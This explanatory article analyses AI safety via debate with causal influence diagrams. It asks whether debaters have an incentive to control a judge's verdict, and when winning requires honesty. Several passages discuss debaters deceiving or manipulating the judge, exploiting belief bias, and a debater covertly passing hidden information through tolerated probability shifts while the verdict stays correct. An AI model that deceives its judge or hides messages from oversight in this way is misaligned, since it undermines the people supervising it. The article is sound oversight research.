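# Do AI debaters have an incentive to control the judge's verdict? The influence-diagram analysis

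## What is AI debate, and how did the 2019 paper draw it?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge. The judge decides which of them won, and this verdict determines both debaters' rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that people could use it to supervise systems far more capable than themselves. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind drew debate as a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of causes and effects that also marks which variables an agent chooses and which it tries to maximise.

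In that graph, the debaters' statements affect the verdict and the verdict affects their rewards, so a debater seems to have something to gain from steering the verdict. That could be a flaw in the design, since a system rewarded for changing a person's mind may learn to deceive. It could also be why the design works, if the surest way to persuade the judge is to be right. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how the game runs and exactly what the DeepMind researchers drew.

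### The game

People can supervise some tasks by showing how to do them. They can supervise others by grading the results, even if they can't do the task themselves. For example, someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Irving and colleagues wanted to supervise tasks where a person can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one, because the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the supposed flaw might not be real, so someone has to be able to rebut the criticism, and then someone has to be able to respond to the rebuttal. Debate continues this exchange until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the person to judge.

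The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

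The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues also propose that the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, and punish one whose opponent catches it being misleading. After training, a user can ask a question and stop after step 2, without holding the debate, because a system trained to win debates should open with an answer it could defend.

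Their running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge now leans towards Alaska, until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after both the second and third statements, each time without knowing something that mattered. So the debate continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

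This exchange leaves out many points, such as how the beaches compare or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot explain why a professional's opening move is best, since the reason is the whole tree of possible games, but the novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. One path is good evidence about the tree only if both players are strong enough to choose the branches that matter.

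### What the judge has to be able to do

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, $H$, that outputs yes or no. In a debate of two statements on a question $q$, Alice picks a statement $x$ to get a yes and Bob picks a reply $y$ to get a no. Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

that is, when some statement of hers leads to a yes whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge on its own could settle only the problems in P, the ones that a computer can solve quickly.

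Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some enormous number with $n$ binary digits, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many there are up to half that number. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the two halves is false too, and Bob points to a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about $n$ rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Before that check, the judge only has to add and subtract. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start, because then Bob has no winning reply.

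For each problem in PSPACE, the theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge that suits it. Human judges can't be tailored to a problem in this way, and Irving and colleagues say explicitly that they offer the complexity results only as analogies. No theorem about PSPACE can show whether real people, or the models that stand in for them, can play the part of $H$.

### The central bet

The proposal rests on an empirical claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they also hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They hope that training by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, will find something close to such an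 equilibrium and stay there. Finally, they hope that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

Irving and colleagues' best illustration of why lying would be harder is a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters may talk freely, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice says honestly that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, can't concede the eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Each lie has to fit a growing number of surrounding facts, and the honest debater needs to find only one that it contradicts. Irving and colleagues played this informally with human debaters and found lying extremely difficult against an opponent who knew how to play. They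 left formal experiments for later.

It also helps that the rules don't force either debater to lie. In a school debate, one team has to defend the wrong side, but here each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the right one. However, a debater that could fool the judge would still win.

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate could fail because of belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob gets one line of argument in reply, and it may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't know whether people are above it. They add that the best debaters would probably use strategies to influence the judge's belief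 bias, which they think helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurts otherwise. They leave open which is easier.

Two 2026 papers suggest that the bet succeeds only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of rhetorical strategies in debate, adds that the judge must recognise an exposed flaw as a flaw.

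### How to read an influence diagram

Researchers describe proposals for safe artificial general intelligence in such different terms that the proposals are hard to compare. Everitt and colleagues therefore redrew the main ones, including debate, as thirteen diagrams in a single notation.

For example, a gardener might have to decide each evening whether to cover her seedlings. The smallest possible diagram of this choice has two nodes: a square for the decision, Cover, and a diamond for the utility, Harvest. An arrow runs from the square to the diamond because her decision affects the harvest.

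Frost is a matter of chance, so it gets a round node, with an arrow into Harvest. In this example, frost comes on 30% of nights, covering the plants takes 1 unit of effort, and frost on bare seedlings does 10 units of damage. If she has to choose without knowing the weather, she loses 1 unit a night by covering the plants and an average of 3 by leaving them bare, so she covers them every night. A dotted arrow from Frost to Cover is an information link, which means that she knows whether frost is coming when she decides. She can then cover the seedlings only on frosty nights, for an average loss of 0.3 units a night. The link gives her more strategies to choose from without forcing her to use any of them, and in this case that saves her 0.7 units a night.

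Two points about the finished graph also apply to debate. First, it contains none of the numbers. If covering the seedlings killed them, the nodes and arrows would be the same, but her best decision would be the opposite. Second, leaving out an arrow is also a claim. No arrow runs from Cover to Frost because putting a sheet over the plants does not change the weather. Everitt and colleagues' general rule is that a directed path should run from one node to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could change the second. In addition, the agent can base a decision only on nodes with an information link into that decision.

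A diagram with several agents must show which agent each decision and utility belongs to, usually by colour. The *Causal Influence Diagram Latex Tutorial*, a drawing guide from Causal Incentives, the research group that developed this line of work, has a separate colour key for each player. Its first worked example, for a single agent, is a chain of three nodes: a decision, a chance variable that the decision affects, and a utility that depends on the chance variable. The debate diagram is built around the same chain.

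### The debate diagram

Everitt and colleagues introduce debate with a question about climate change. Suppose a user asks an AI system which policy is best if we want a healthy climate in 100 years. Following the advice for a century before giving the reward would be too slow for training, and bad advice would do a lot of damage in the meantime. In a debate between two systems, the user can instead give the reward today to the one that convinces them, and the other gets nothing.

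Their diagram has these nodes:

| Node | What it stands for | Type | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $Q$ | The user's question | Chance | Neither debater |
| $A_i^1$ | Debater 1's *i*th statement | Decision | Debater 1 (red) |
| $A_i^2$ | Debater 2's *i*th statement | Decision | Debater 2 (green) |
| $J$ | The user's judgment, that is, the verdict | Chance | Neither debater |
| $R^1$ | Debater 1's reward | Utility | Debater 1 (red) |
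| $R^2$ | Debater 2's reward | Utility | Debater 2 (green) |

The symbols and colours are theirs. The caption assigns decisions and utilities to the two debaters and to nobody else, which leaves $Q$ and $J$ as chance nodes. The judge is therefore part of the environment here. The verdict responds to what the debaters say, with some probability for each outcome, but the user has no utility of their own and no strategy to optimise. (Elsewhere in the same paper the human does appear as an agent with actions, so this was a choice.)

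As for the arrows, the commentary puts one dependence into words: the reward $R^k$ of debater $k$ depends on the judgment $J$. That gives an arrow from $J$ to each reward. The others follow from the rules of the game:

- An information link from $Q$ to every statement, because both debaters see the question.
- An information link from each statement to every later one, because the debaters take turns and hear each other.
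- A causal arrow from every statement to $J$, because the judge reads the whole debate.
- A causal arrow from $Q$ to $J$, because the judge knows the question as well.

The diagram for a debate with two statements per side has seventeen arrows. Ten are information links, four from the question and six between statements. The other seven are causal, with four from the statements to the verdict, one from the question to the verdict, and two from the verdict to the rewards. Irving and colleagues also allow the debaters to give their opening answers simultaneously, which would remove the link between the two openings.

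Every route from one of debater 1's statements to debater 1's reward passes through the verdict, $J$. The shortest is $A_1^1 \to J \to R^1$. A longer one, $A_1^1 \to A_1^2 \to J \to R^1$, also goes through the opponent, since what debater 1 says affects how debater 2 replies, and the reply affects the judge. Being right or helping the user therefore raises a debater's reward only so far as it affects the verdict.

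The graph doesn't show that the debate is zero-sum. The diamonds for the two debaters' rewards both depend on the verdict, and they would be drawn the same way if the judge could reward both debaters at once. The graph doesn't show the judge's instructions either. Irving and colleagues would have the judge favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing, while Everitt and colleagues write of the system that manages to convince the user. A judge who followed the first rule perfectly and a judge who rewarded charm would have the same arrows, with different probabilities inside the node $J$.

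Red and green also mark two roles, which a single model can play. Irving and colleagues intended debaters to train by self-play, and in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), one agent takes both sides during training. The judge in that sketch is a simulation of a human. Similarly, the 2018 proposal suggested that a model that predicts human verdicts could judge most debates to save human time. $J$ is then the output of another trained model, and the arrows into it don't change.

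### No variable for the truth

Everitt and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee that the winning answer is correct", and they value the setup because it gives the user a powerful way to find holes in a suggested answer. But neither their commentary nor the caption names a variable for the true answer.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate differently. Chance selects a state of the world, $w$, and both debaters see $w$ and the question before they argue. A function of the world, the question and the answer can measure how good an answer is. For example, if the question is which restaurant to visit, the function could give the asker's dissatisfaction with each one. As an influence diagram, this model has an extra round node for $w$, with a dotted arrow into every statement.

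Everitt and colleagues explain that a modeller may leave variables out to keep a diagram simple, as long as the remaining relationships are still right. Leaving out a node for the truth meets that condition for some questions. For example, arithmetic fixes the number of primes below a million, so the question alone determines the answer, and a separate truth node would add nothing to $Q$.

How long the passport office takes to issue a passport, by contrast, is a fact about the world that cannot be worked out from the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Under the rule for decisions, a debater's statement can depend only on the nodes with links into it, and here those are the question and the earlier statements. Read strictly, then, the diagram has debaters that cannot adjust what they say to the facts, which nobody intended. The natural repair is to let $Q$ hold more than the wording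 of the question. Irving and colleagues do something like this. Their questions can come with context too large to show to the judge, up to the whole internet, and the debaters reveal small pieces of it as they argue. The debaters then have the facts, but the arrow from $Q$ to $J$ needs qualifying, because the judge sees only part of $Q$. The other repair is to add a node for the state of the world, which has the advantage of separating what the debaters know from what the judge knows.

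### Did the authors find an incentive?

An instrumental control incentive is, informally, an incentive to influence a variable as a means to higher utility. Everitt and colleagues did not say that they drew debate to expose such an incentive on the verdict. Their discussion of debate does not contain the word "incentive", and the term "control incentive" appears nowhere in their 2019 paper. Some of them formally defined instrumental control incentives in later work.

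The 2019 paper does infer incentives from causal paths elsewhere. It considers a system that predicts share prices and whose predictions can move the market, and says this system has "both incentive and ability to affect the world state with its answer". Its conclusion describes the problem as a causal path from the answer to the world state to the reward. The debate diagram contains the same path, with the verdict in place of the world state. The paper doesn't draw the same inference for debaters, possibly because influencing the outcome of a forecast is obviously a malfunction, whereas debaters are supposed to persuade the judge.

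After training, a system may run with fixed parameters and receive no reward, so the 2019 paper calls its utility "a kind of fiction". The paper argues that incentives are still useful for predicting behaviour, because the system goes on acting as if it were maximising the reward it trained on. It also acknowledges that concerns about bounded rationality, or about adversarial inputs to an imperfect system, do not show up prominently in this kind of analysis.

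Interest in control grew later. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a summary written about two years after the first papers, Everitt, Carey and colleagues list manipulating users among the behaviours that training might encourage, and give such worries as their reason for developing a formal theory of incentives. The group's drawing guide now includes marks for nodes that have a "value of control" or a "feasible control incentive". The caption of the 2019 debate diagram mentions only the two colours that show ownership. Anyone who says the diagram shows an incentive to control the verdict is therefore applying a later definition, and has to work out from the graph whether it fits.

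## Does the graph show an incentive to control the verdict?

By the definition that researchers settled on in 2021, the debate graph permits a control incentive on the verdict, because one arrow leads from a debater's statement to the verdict and another leads from the verdict to the debater's reward. How much this result means depends on the definition, which changed twice in two years, and on the assumption that a single agent makes a single decision, an assumption that fits debate badly.

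### How the definition changed

The first version appeared a few months before the debate diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, gave an agent an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could get more utility by choosing how that variable behaves, in addition to making its own decision. Write $V(\pi)$ for the agent's expected utility under a policy $\pi$, which is its rule for deciding, and $V(\pi, g)$ for its expected utility when the variable $X$ also follows a new rule $g$ for responding to its causes. The condition is then

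$$\max_{\pi,\,g} V(\pi, g) \;-\; \max_{\pi} V(\pi) \;>\; 0.$$

The first term is the best the agent can do if it picks both rules, and the second is the best it can do if it picks only its own. Decision analysts already called this gain the value of control, and described it as what a decision maker would pay a "hypothetical wizard" to set the variable. The gardener from the earlier example loses 1 unit a night without a forecast. A wizard who abolished frost would save her that unit, so frost has a positive value of control for her.

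But she can't abolish frost, and wishing she could doesn't change what she does. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) made the same objection in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, using chess as an example. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an incentive to intervene to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. The definition therefore overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

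Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They avoided the term "control incentive" because they thought it should cover only variables that the agent can influence. Under the 2019 definition, ability was separate from incentive, which is why the paper with the debate diagram mentions both when discussing the share-price predictor.

In 2020, Carey and colleagues combined incentive and ability. Their "control incentive" counts only the effect that the agent's decision has on its utility through the variable. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) renamed it the instrumental control incentive, because the agent controls the variable as a tool for getting utility. They also restored the 2019 concept's older name, value of control. They made a smaller change to how the definition treats the decision context, which is what the agent observes when it decides.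 In the 2020 version, the incentive had to appear in some context, which could differ between optimal policies. The 2021 version fixes the context first, so an agent can have the incentive in one context and lack it in another.

### The definition in full

A decision can affect utility by several routes, and the definition has to isolate the one through $X$. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Posting the lecture can affect the results both directly and by changing attendance. To isolate the effect of attendance, we can suppose that the lecture is not online but the students who attend are exactly those who would have attended if it were. Any resulting change in the test results must come through attendance.

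This is a nested counterfactual: a "what if" about utility that contains another "what if" about $X$. With it, *Agent Incentives* defines an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in a given decision context $c$. Whichever optimal policy the agent follows, it must be true that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{X_d} \mid c\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid c\,].$$

Here $d$ is an alternative decision, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the agent had chosen $d$. The left side is the utility the agent would expect if $X$ took that value while everything else still followed from the agent's real decision. The right side is the utility it actually expects. If the two differ, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its utility.

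Because the condition is $\neq$ rather than $<$, an agent can have a control incentive on $X$ even when its influence on $X$ harms the agent's own objective. For example, a medicine might cure a patient but raise their blood pressure. A doctor who cares about the patient's overall health then has a control incentive on blood pressure, although the doctor would prefer that the medicine didn't affect it.

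### Why a path is enough

Nobody has to calculate these expectations to find out where an incentive could arise. *Agent Incentives* proves that a graph with one decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to one of the agent's utility nodes:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

"Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the graph's probabilities produces the incentive.

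The path is necessary because the two sides of the condition are equal if either half of the path is missing. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the decision can't change $X$, so $X_d$ is just $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to any utility node, the decision may change $X$, but that won't change the agent's utility.

One example is enough to prove that a path is sufficient. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every variable along the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. Now give $X$ the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0. The rest of the path copies that 0, so utility falls from 1 to 0, which shows that the incentive exists. The same construction works for any graph with such a path.

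### One debater and one verdict

The worked examples in *Agent Incentives* are a grade predictor and a system that recommends posts, so applying its theorem to debate takes further reasoning. The theorem covers one decision, while a debate has at least two. We can treat debater 1's opening statement as the decision and fix both debater 2's policy for replying and debater 1's own policy for its remaining turns. The later statements then work like chance nodes, which respond to what came before by a fixed rule. That leaves a graph with one decision, and the path from the opening statement to the verdict to debater 1's reward meets the criterion.

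Suppose debater 1 gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and its best opening would win 70% of the time, while a duller one would win 40%. With its best opening, its expected reward is 0.7. If it played that opening but the judge returned the verdict that the duller one would have led to, its expected reward would be 0.4. Because the two expected rewards differ, debater 1 has a control incentive on the verdict under the definition.

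In the debate graph, statements can affect the reward only through the verdict, so swapping in a different verdict replaces a statement's entire effect on the reward. Debater 1 therefore has an incentive to control the verdict exactly when some statement it could make would give it a worse chance of winning than its best one. The incentive would disappear only if every possible statement had the same chance of winning, and then training would have nothing to reinforce. So a debater has this incentive in any debate from which it can still learn to argue better.

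The incentive looks more sinister in the post recommender, which earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the graph admits a control incentive on the opinions. *Agent Incentives* suggests that the system might stir up strong emotions because emotional users may be easier to predict. It also discusses the worry that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer, which it describes as a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the verdict is the behaviour. The graphs for debate and the recommender contain the same path, but the recommender's designers wanted it to leave people's opinions alone, whereas debate would be pointless if the judge never changed their mind.

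The criterion also allows an incentive on the opponent's reply, because that reply lies on a longer path from the opening to the reward. In the vacation debate, Alice's point about the passport prompts Bob to answer that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Alice would do better if the judge heard her point but Bob replied as if she had said something vaguer. She therefore has a control incentive on Bob's reply even though her actual influence on it hurts her, as with the medicine and the blood pressure.

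### What a debater would like to change but can't

Suppose the judge in the vacation debate also has an official table of passport processing times. The table affects the verdict, which affects Bob's reward. Bob would gain if he could change the table to list two days for expedited passports, so the table has value of control for him. But neither debater's statements can change it, so he has no control incentive on it.

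The same reasoning sorts the other variables. From the point of view of debater 1's opening statement, with the later policies fixed, the graph admits the following:

| Variable | Can the opening affect it? | Value of control for debater 1? | Control incentive for debater 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's question | No | Yes | No |
| Evidence nobody can alter | No | Yes | No |
| The opponent's reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
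| The verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The opponent's reward | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, debater 1 has no incentive to control debater 2's reward because no arrow leads from that reward to debater 1's. Debate is zero-sum, so every policy that is good for debater 1 lowers debater 2's reward, but this is a side effect of winning, which the definition deliberately leaves out. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. That applies here, since a debater whose only goal is to win will behave just like one whose goal is to make its opponent lose.

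The row for evidence depends on how finely the modeller draws the graph. In the game with the hidden photograph, the debaters can't change the photograph, but they choose which pixel the judge sees. A single node for "the evidence" would not separate the two. With two nodes, the photograph has only value of control, while the revealed pixel is downstream of a debater's decision and admits a control incentive. The same distinction applies to the processing times if the judge sees only the row of the table that Bob chooses to read out. Evidence limits a debater's influence only to the extent that the judge sees it independently of what the debaters choose to show.

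### Neither size nor direction

The criterion rules out an incentive when the graph has no path, whatever the probabilities, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test can overestimate incentives, because a graph may permit an incentive that the real probabilities don't produce. They expect such cases to be rare, and think a 1995 result by Christopher Meek could probably be adapted to incentives. Meek showed that if a graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions.

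Debaters almost certainly have an incentive to control the verdict, because a judge who listens to the arguments will almost certainly favour some over others. It would be more useful to know how strong the incentive is, but *Agent Incentives* says that its results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. The graph is the same whether the judge gives the best opening a 70% chance of winning and the next best 40%, or gives them 51% and 50%.

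The graph also doesn't show whether the incentive to control the verdict pulls a debater towards the truth, because that depends on the probabilities inside the verdict node. Suppose one judge sides with an accurate opening 70% of the time and with a misleading one 40% of the time, and another judge does the reverse. The graph and the size of the incentive are the same for both judges, but the first rewards accuracy and the second rewards deception.

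Even with those numbers, the incentive needn't determine what a debater says, since several statements may win equally often. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater could do with that freedom. In its model, one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. The judge's check has some tolerance, so the first debater can shift its reports slightly without losing. The paper shows that these shifts can pass on information about a hypothesis unrelated to the debate, and that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the verdict is correct throughout. A control incentive on the verdict wouldn't reveal the shifts, because the debater's reward is nearly the same with or without them.

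*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive from an intention. Intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. The two share graphical criteria, so the debate graph allows for a debater that intends to sway the judge, but determining whether a particular trained system has that intention requires examining the system itself.

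### What changes with two debaters

So far, debater 2's policy has stayed fixed while debater 1 looked for its best statement, but in training both debaters learn. The right kind of model for this is the multi-agent influence diagram, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2003. The debate diagram is one of these, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium between the two debaters' policies.

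Koller and Milch also worked out how to read from the graph which decisions depend on which. One decision is strategically relevant to another if changing the rule for making the first can change the best way to make the second. To test this, the modeller adds a node for the first decision's rule and checks whether the agent making the second decision could still learn something about its own later utility from knowing that rule, given what it already observes and the choice it makes.

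In the debate diagram, the rule behind debater 2's reply is relevant to debater 1's opening, since the reply comes later and can change the verdict. By the time debater 2 replies, it knows the question and has heard the opening, so the rule debater 1 used to choose the opening doesn't matter. The only rules relevant to each statement are therefore those for later statements, so the debate can in principle be solved backwards from the last one.

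Two realistic changes mean that the debaters' decisions can no longer be solved one at a time. If the debaters give their opening answers simultaneously, as Irving and colleagues allow, each debater's best opening depends on how the other chooses theirs, so the two choices have to be solved together. The same happens if debater 1 knows a fact that debater 2 doesn't, and the fact affects the verdict. Debater 2 must then work out what the opening reveals about the fact, which depends on how debater 1 chooses its openings. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this structure with a job market. A worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree. What a degree shows about a worker depends on which workers choose to get one.

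Because each debater remembers everything it has seen and said, a theorem of Koller and Milch guarantees at least one equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or honest, or that the debaters have a control incentive in it. Suppose the debaters open simultaneously, each in a technical or a plain style, and the judge sides with debater 1 if the styles match and with debater 2 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both debaters choose each style with equal probability. Debater 1 then wins half the time whichever style it chooses, so by the single-decision definition it has no control incentive on the verdict, even though the two styles alone determine the verdict. If debater 2 instead chooses the technical style 60% of the time, debater 1 can win 60% of the time by always choosing that style, so it has a control incentive again.

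The graph and the judge are the same in those two cases. The comparison also weakens the argument that missing incentives should be rare. In a fixed environment, every choice would be equally good only by coincidence, but in a game an opponent may have good reason to make them equally good.

Hammond and colleagues note that existing results on incentives were limited to one agent making one decision, and they call the extension to several agents an important next step. They introduce the causal game, which adds causal reasoning to Koller and Milch's diagrams and lets one ask whether an agent has a given incentive in *any* rational outcome. For debate, one might also ask whether the agent has that incentive in *every* rational outcome. The styles example shows that the answers can differ from those for a fixed opponent.

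A causal game can also include a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows to show which rules respond to which. An analyst can then distinguish a change that the agents know about in advance, and can adapt to, from one that takes them by surprise. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simplified model of the British home insurance market. The regulator had proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices, and expected customers to be better off on average. In the model, the two insurers charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. Once they adapt to it, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, and the average customer is £28.88 worse off. A new instruction to a debate judge could also make things worse if its designers tested it only against the debaters they had already trained.

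*MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to stop agents from gaming their rewards over many steps, applies the 2021 theorem to one action at a time. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has, at each action, a control incentive on all later states and rewards. If a debate is treated the same way, a debater may have an incentive to control every later statement and the verdict when it opens, but only the verdict and its own reward when it closes. This analysis covers several turns but still holds the opponent's policy fixed. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a causal Bayesian game, in which the causal structure is uncertain. That would suit debaters who don't know whether the judge reads the evidence or only listens to them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on causal games, among other models.

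Researchers who design debate protocols use a different test. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a protocol succeeds if the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. The test concerns what the incentive to move the verdict leads debaters to do once each has adapted to the other, not whether they have that incentive. Applying it requires knowing how likely the judge is to side with the truth and what a debater loses by arguing for something else.

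## When does winning the verdict require telling the truth?

Winning requires telling the truth only if the true answer can affect the verdict in some way other than through the debaters' choice of words. Even then, the debaters will tell the truth only if the judge sides with the true answer in more than half of their disagreements. The 2019 diagram has no variable for the true answer, so the first step is to add one.

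Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that both debaters know which is true, but the judge doesn't. Let $T$ be the true answer. $T$ is a round node because nobody in the debate chooses it, and it has an information link to each debater's decision. To keep the graphs small, assume that the question is fixed, that each debater makes its whole case in a single statement, $S^1$ or $S^2$, and that the two speak simultaneously.

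Everitt and colleagues explain that a diagram has to include any variable that accounts for a correlation between others. The true answer can be such a variable in a debate. If two debaters separately say that a passport takes two weeks, the most likely reason is that it does.

Neither the 2019 paper nor *Agent Incentives* analyses debate with such a node, so the graphs and the numerical game that follow extend their methods.

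### When is a fact worth knowing?

The gardener from the earlier example saves 0.7 units a night by knowing whether frost is coming. This saving is the value of information of frost, which is the increase in her expected utility from observing it before she decides. As *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* points out in a similar example about a sprinkler, this comparison assumes that the person adapts to having the information. A gardener who covered her plants every night, whatever the forecast, would gain nothing from it.

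A fact can be worth knowing only if it carries information about the agent's utility beyond what the agent already knows. The test for this is called d-separation. It looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and asks whether the things we already know block it:

- **Chain.** Frost kills seedlings, and dead seedlings reduce the harvest. Once we know how many seedlings died, frost carries no further information about the harvest.
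- **Fork.** Frost kills seedlings and also freezes the pond. Ice on the pond is a sign of dead seedlings, but not if we already know whether there was frost.
- **Collider.** Frost and slugs both kill seedlings. They have nothing to do with each other until we see dead seedlings, and then ruling out slugs makes frost more likely.

Knowing the middle variable therefore blocks a chain or a fork, but knowing the middle variable or any of its effects opens a collider. If what we know blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and learning one then gives no information about the other.

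*Agent Incentives* proves that a graph with one decision $D$ admits positive value of information for a variable $X$ if and only if, once $X$ has an information link to $D$,

$$X \not\perp U \mid \{D\} \cup \{\text{the agent's other observations}\}.$$

Here $U$ stands for the utilities that the decision can affect, and $\not\perp$ means "not d-separated from". The test applies only to variables that the decision can't affect.

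An agent has a response incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, some change in $X$ would change the decision. A graph admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when it still has a directed path from $X$ to the decision after removing the information links from observations that can't help the agent.

A system can have a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university's system for predicting students' grades, which is given each student's high school but not their race. In this example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects their grades. Race has no value of information because learning it wouldn't improve a prediction that already uses the school. The system still has a response incentive on race, since a student of another race might have gone to a different school and received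 a different prediction. Similarly, a debater can have a response incentive on the truth even when the truth has no value of information.

### A lone adviser

Consider first a lone adviser, a single AI system that argues to a judge with no opponent and earns its reward if the judge accepts its answer. If the judge has nothing to go on except the adviser's statement, the graph is a chain:

$$T \dashrightarrow S \to J \to R.$$

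The adviser knows its own statement, which blocks the only path from the truth to the reward. The truth therefore has no value of information, and the adviser has no response incentive on it.

Suppose the judge accepts "passports take two weeks" 80% of the time and "passports take six weeks" 60% of the time, whichever is true. The adviser does best by always saying two weeks. If the two answers are true equally often, telling the truth would succeed only 70% of the time. If the judge found both answers equally believable, honesty would neither help nor hurt the adviser.

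### Two debaters and a judge who can only listen

Adding an opponent opens a second path, $T \dashrightarrow S^2 \to J \to R^1$. Debater 1 hasn't heard debater 2's statement when it speaks, so nothing blocks this path, and the truth can have value of information, but only as a clue to what debater 2 will do. For example, suppose again that debater 1 wins if the two debaters use the same style. If debater 2 speaks technically when answer A is true and plainly when B is true, debater 1 can use the truth to predict debater 2's style and match it.

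For any pair of statements, each debater's chance of winning is the same whatever the truth is. Because the debate is zero-sum, each debater has a strategy that secures its fair share of wins against any opponent, and in this graph that strategy doesn't need to depend on the truth. If both debaters play this way, neither can win more often by using the truth, so ignoring it is an equilibrium.

When the judge's verdict doesn't depend on which answer is true, truth-telling can also be an equilibrium, but only if the judge sides with each answer exactly half the time in a disagreement. Debaters would then do just as well by lying. Suppose instead that the judge sides with answer A 60% of the time. A debater that says B against an opponent that says A wins only 40% of the time, so both say A. If the judge leans towards B, both say B.

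Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*. It covers games in which two players have opposed interests and their private information doesn't directly affect their payoffs. The result assumes that each player's information reveals enough about the other's. It also assumes that at least one player's strategy lets an observer identify what that player would do with each piece of information, as any strategy without randomisation does. In equilibrium, each player is then indifferent among all the actions it ever takes, even after seeing what its opponent did.

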